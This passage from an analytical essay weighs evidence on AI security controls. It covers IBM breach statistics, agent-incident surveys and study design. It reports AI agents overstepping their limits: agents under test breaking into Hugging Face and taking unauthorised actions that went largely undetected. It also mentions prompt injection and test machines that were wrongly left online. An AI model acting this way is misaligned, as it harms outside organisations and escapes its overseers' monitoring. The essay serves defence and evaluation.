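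| Share of all organisations that lack the controls (P) | Relative risk from the 97% figure | Relative risk from the 92% figure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32.3 | 11.5 |
| 80% | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 1.3 |
| 92% | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| 97% | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If half of all organisations lacked proper controls, IBM's figures would be striking. If nine in ten lacked them, which is plausible for a new technology, the 2025 figure would suggest that controls have a substantial benefit and the 2026 figure a small one. If 97 per cent lacked them, the 2025 figure would suggest no benefit, because breached organisations would lack controls as often as organisations in general.

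The share of organisations with no AI governance policies is a poor substitute for P, because a company can easily have a written policy without software that restricts access, or the reverse. PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* reports that this share was 63 per cent in IBM's 2025 study, which would give a relative risk of 19 if used as P.

We can't calculate P from IBM's sample either. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) shows that all 602 organisations in the later study had suffered a data breach of some kind. IBM could still make a useful comparison by publishing how many of the organisations with other kinds of breach ran AI systems without proper access controls. If that share were far below 92 per cent, the case for the controls would be much stronger.

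Even with a reliable P, problems would remain. The group that had controls contains only two or three companies, so one different answer could change the relative risk by a third. Hindsight also affects the answers, because staff at a company whose AI system has been broken into will naturally conclude that its access controls were not "proper", while a company that had identical controls but no intrusion might call them adequate. The fall from 97 to 92 per cent could come from a different sample, so it is not evidence of progress.

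Access controls are still worth having. Joos reports that in about one in five affected companies, the attacker entered through a compromised programming interface, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. A gateway or a token with narrow permissions directly addresses these ordinary weaknesses.

The survey figures for agents are even harder to interpret. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced in April that 65 per cent of respondents had experienced incidents related to AI agents in the past year. Token Security commissioned the survey, which ran online in January with 418 IT and security respondents, according to The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*. In a second Cloud Security Alliance survey published the same month, only 47 per cent reported a security incident involving an agent. The first survey's "agent-related incidents" may include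 accidents that aren't security incidents, which could explain part of the gap.

Press reports have made the first figure sound worse. Among organisations with an incident, 61 per cent had data exposed, 43 per cent had operations disrupted and 35 per cent lost money. That means about 40 per cent of all respondents had data exposed and about 23 per cent lost money. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* instead reports that 65 per cent of enterprises had incidents with all three consequences.

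The real number could also be higher than in either survey. In the first, 82 per cent of organisations had agents running that they hadn't known about, and organisations can't report incidents caused by agents they don't know exist. The Alliance publishes its own AI Controls Matrix, so it is well placed to ask respondents which of those controls they use and to compare their incidents. That would still be a survey of volunteers, but it would provide some evidence of whether the matrix helps.

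### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The digital rights group EFF cites this breach and a later one involving an Australian health service to argue for better enforcement of ordinary security. In *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, McKinney and Python (2026) write that large AI companies tested agents on internet-connected systems without basic precautions and, because of poor monitoring, didn't detect most of the incidents until long afterwards. They believe common-sense practices would probably have prevented the breaches.

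The two missing practices, separating risky systems from the internet and monitoring what they do, are much older than language models. RAND and the NSA both recommend versions of them for AI. There is a strong technical argument for separation, because an agent on a machine with no route to the internet can't reach Hugging Face, while monitoring alone can't guarantee that.

Complying with a blueprint would not necessarily have prevented the breach, because a company can believe it has isolated a system when it hasn't. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga describes this problem in separate incidents at Anthropic. The models were told that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. If an auditor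 had asked, staff might well have said in good faith that the tests were isolated.

Nobody can calculate an incident rate from one breach. Other companies may have tested agents with the same gaps and had no incident, or followed the guidance carefully and had one anyway. Without knowing how many companies are in each group, we can't tell how much the missing precautions raised the risk. People also tend to look for missing controls after a breach, and they would probably find some at most companies that haven't been breached.

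The case shows another difficulty with comparing organisations. Hugging Face suffered the breach, but it was OpenAI that lacked the precautions. A study that matched each organisation's incidents with its own controls would count the breach against Hugging Face and might record no incident for OpenAI. The same problem could arise if an injected instruction made the claims assistant send malicious email to a plumber's firm.

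Incident counts also depend on detection. According to the same TechRadar article, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, while the author counts over 80. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach there. If a researcher had surveyed the Australian agency before then, it might well have reported no incident. The author also warns that many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so the evidence may be gone by the time they hear about a breach. His company sells security services, but the point about logs is sound, and the insurer could keep its own logs for a year.

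### What a better study would need

Serious incidents are rare enough that a comparison needs many organisations. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

organisations, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares with an incident in each group. If a blueprint halved the yearly risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent, about 900 adopters and 900 non-adopters would be enough. If it halved the claims frequency that At-Bay reported, from 0.12 to 0.06 per cent, the study would need about 39,000 in each group. That is more than the number of organisations that held a Cyber Essentials certificate in early 2024. Adjusting for size and exposure would usually require more still.

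Few companies would hand over their incident records for such a study. Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues observe that data on security, incidents and losses have long been too sensitive to share, and propose cryptographic methods that compute totals for a group without revealing any member's data. A group of insurers could use such a method to compare, for example, losses from AI agents that have a separate payment program with losses from those that don't. The totals would still omit incidents that members fail to notice.

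Planted attacks, like the fake payments that test the claims handler, could help with that. A researcher could send the same harmless injections to every participating company, with its permission, and record how many the staff noticed. In the example of the two insurers, she would find detection rates of 20 and 80 per cent. Dividing the reported incidents by these rates gives estimated totals of 2 / 0.2 = 10 and 4 / 0.8 = 5, so the safer insurer again has the lower figure. The correction works only if staff are as likely to notice the planted attacks as real ones.

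Choosing the groups fairly is harder. Ideally, she would assign the blueprint at random, but no insurer would agree to leave its payment tool unprotected for an experiment. It might agree to a staggered start, with half of a group of companies, chosen at random, adopting the blueprint this year and the rest next year. Contract rules offer another possibility. In Pye Tait's survey, 35 per cent of Cyber Essentials holders said they first obtained it mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common main reason. If a large customer began to require an AI blueprint from suppliers above a certain contract value, a researcher could compare suppliers just above the threshold with those just below it. Managers' enthusiasm for security would then have much less influence on who adopted the blueprint.
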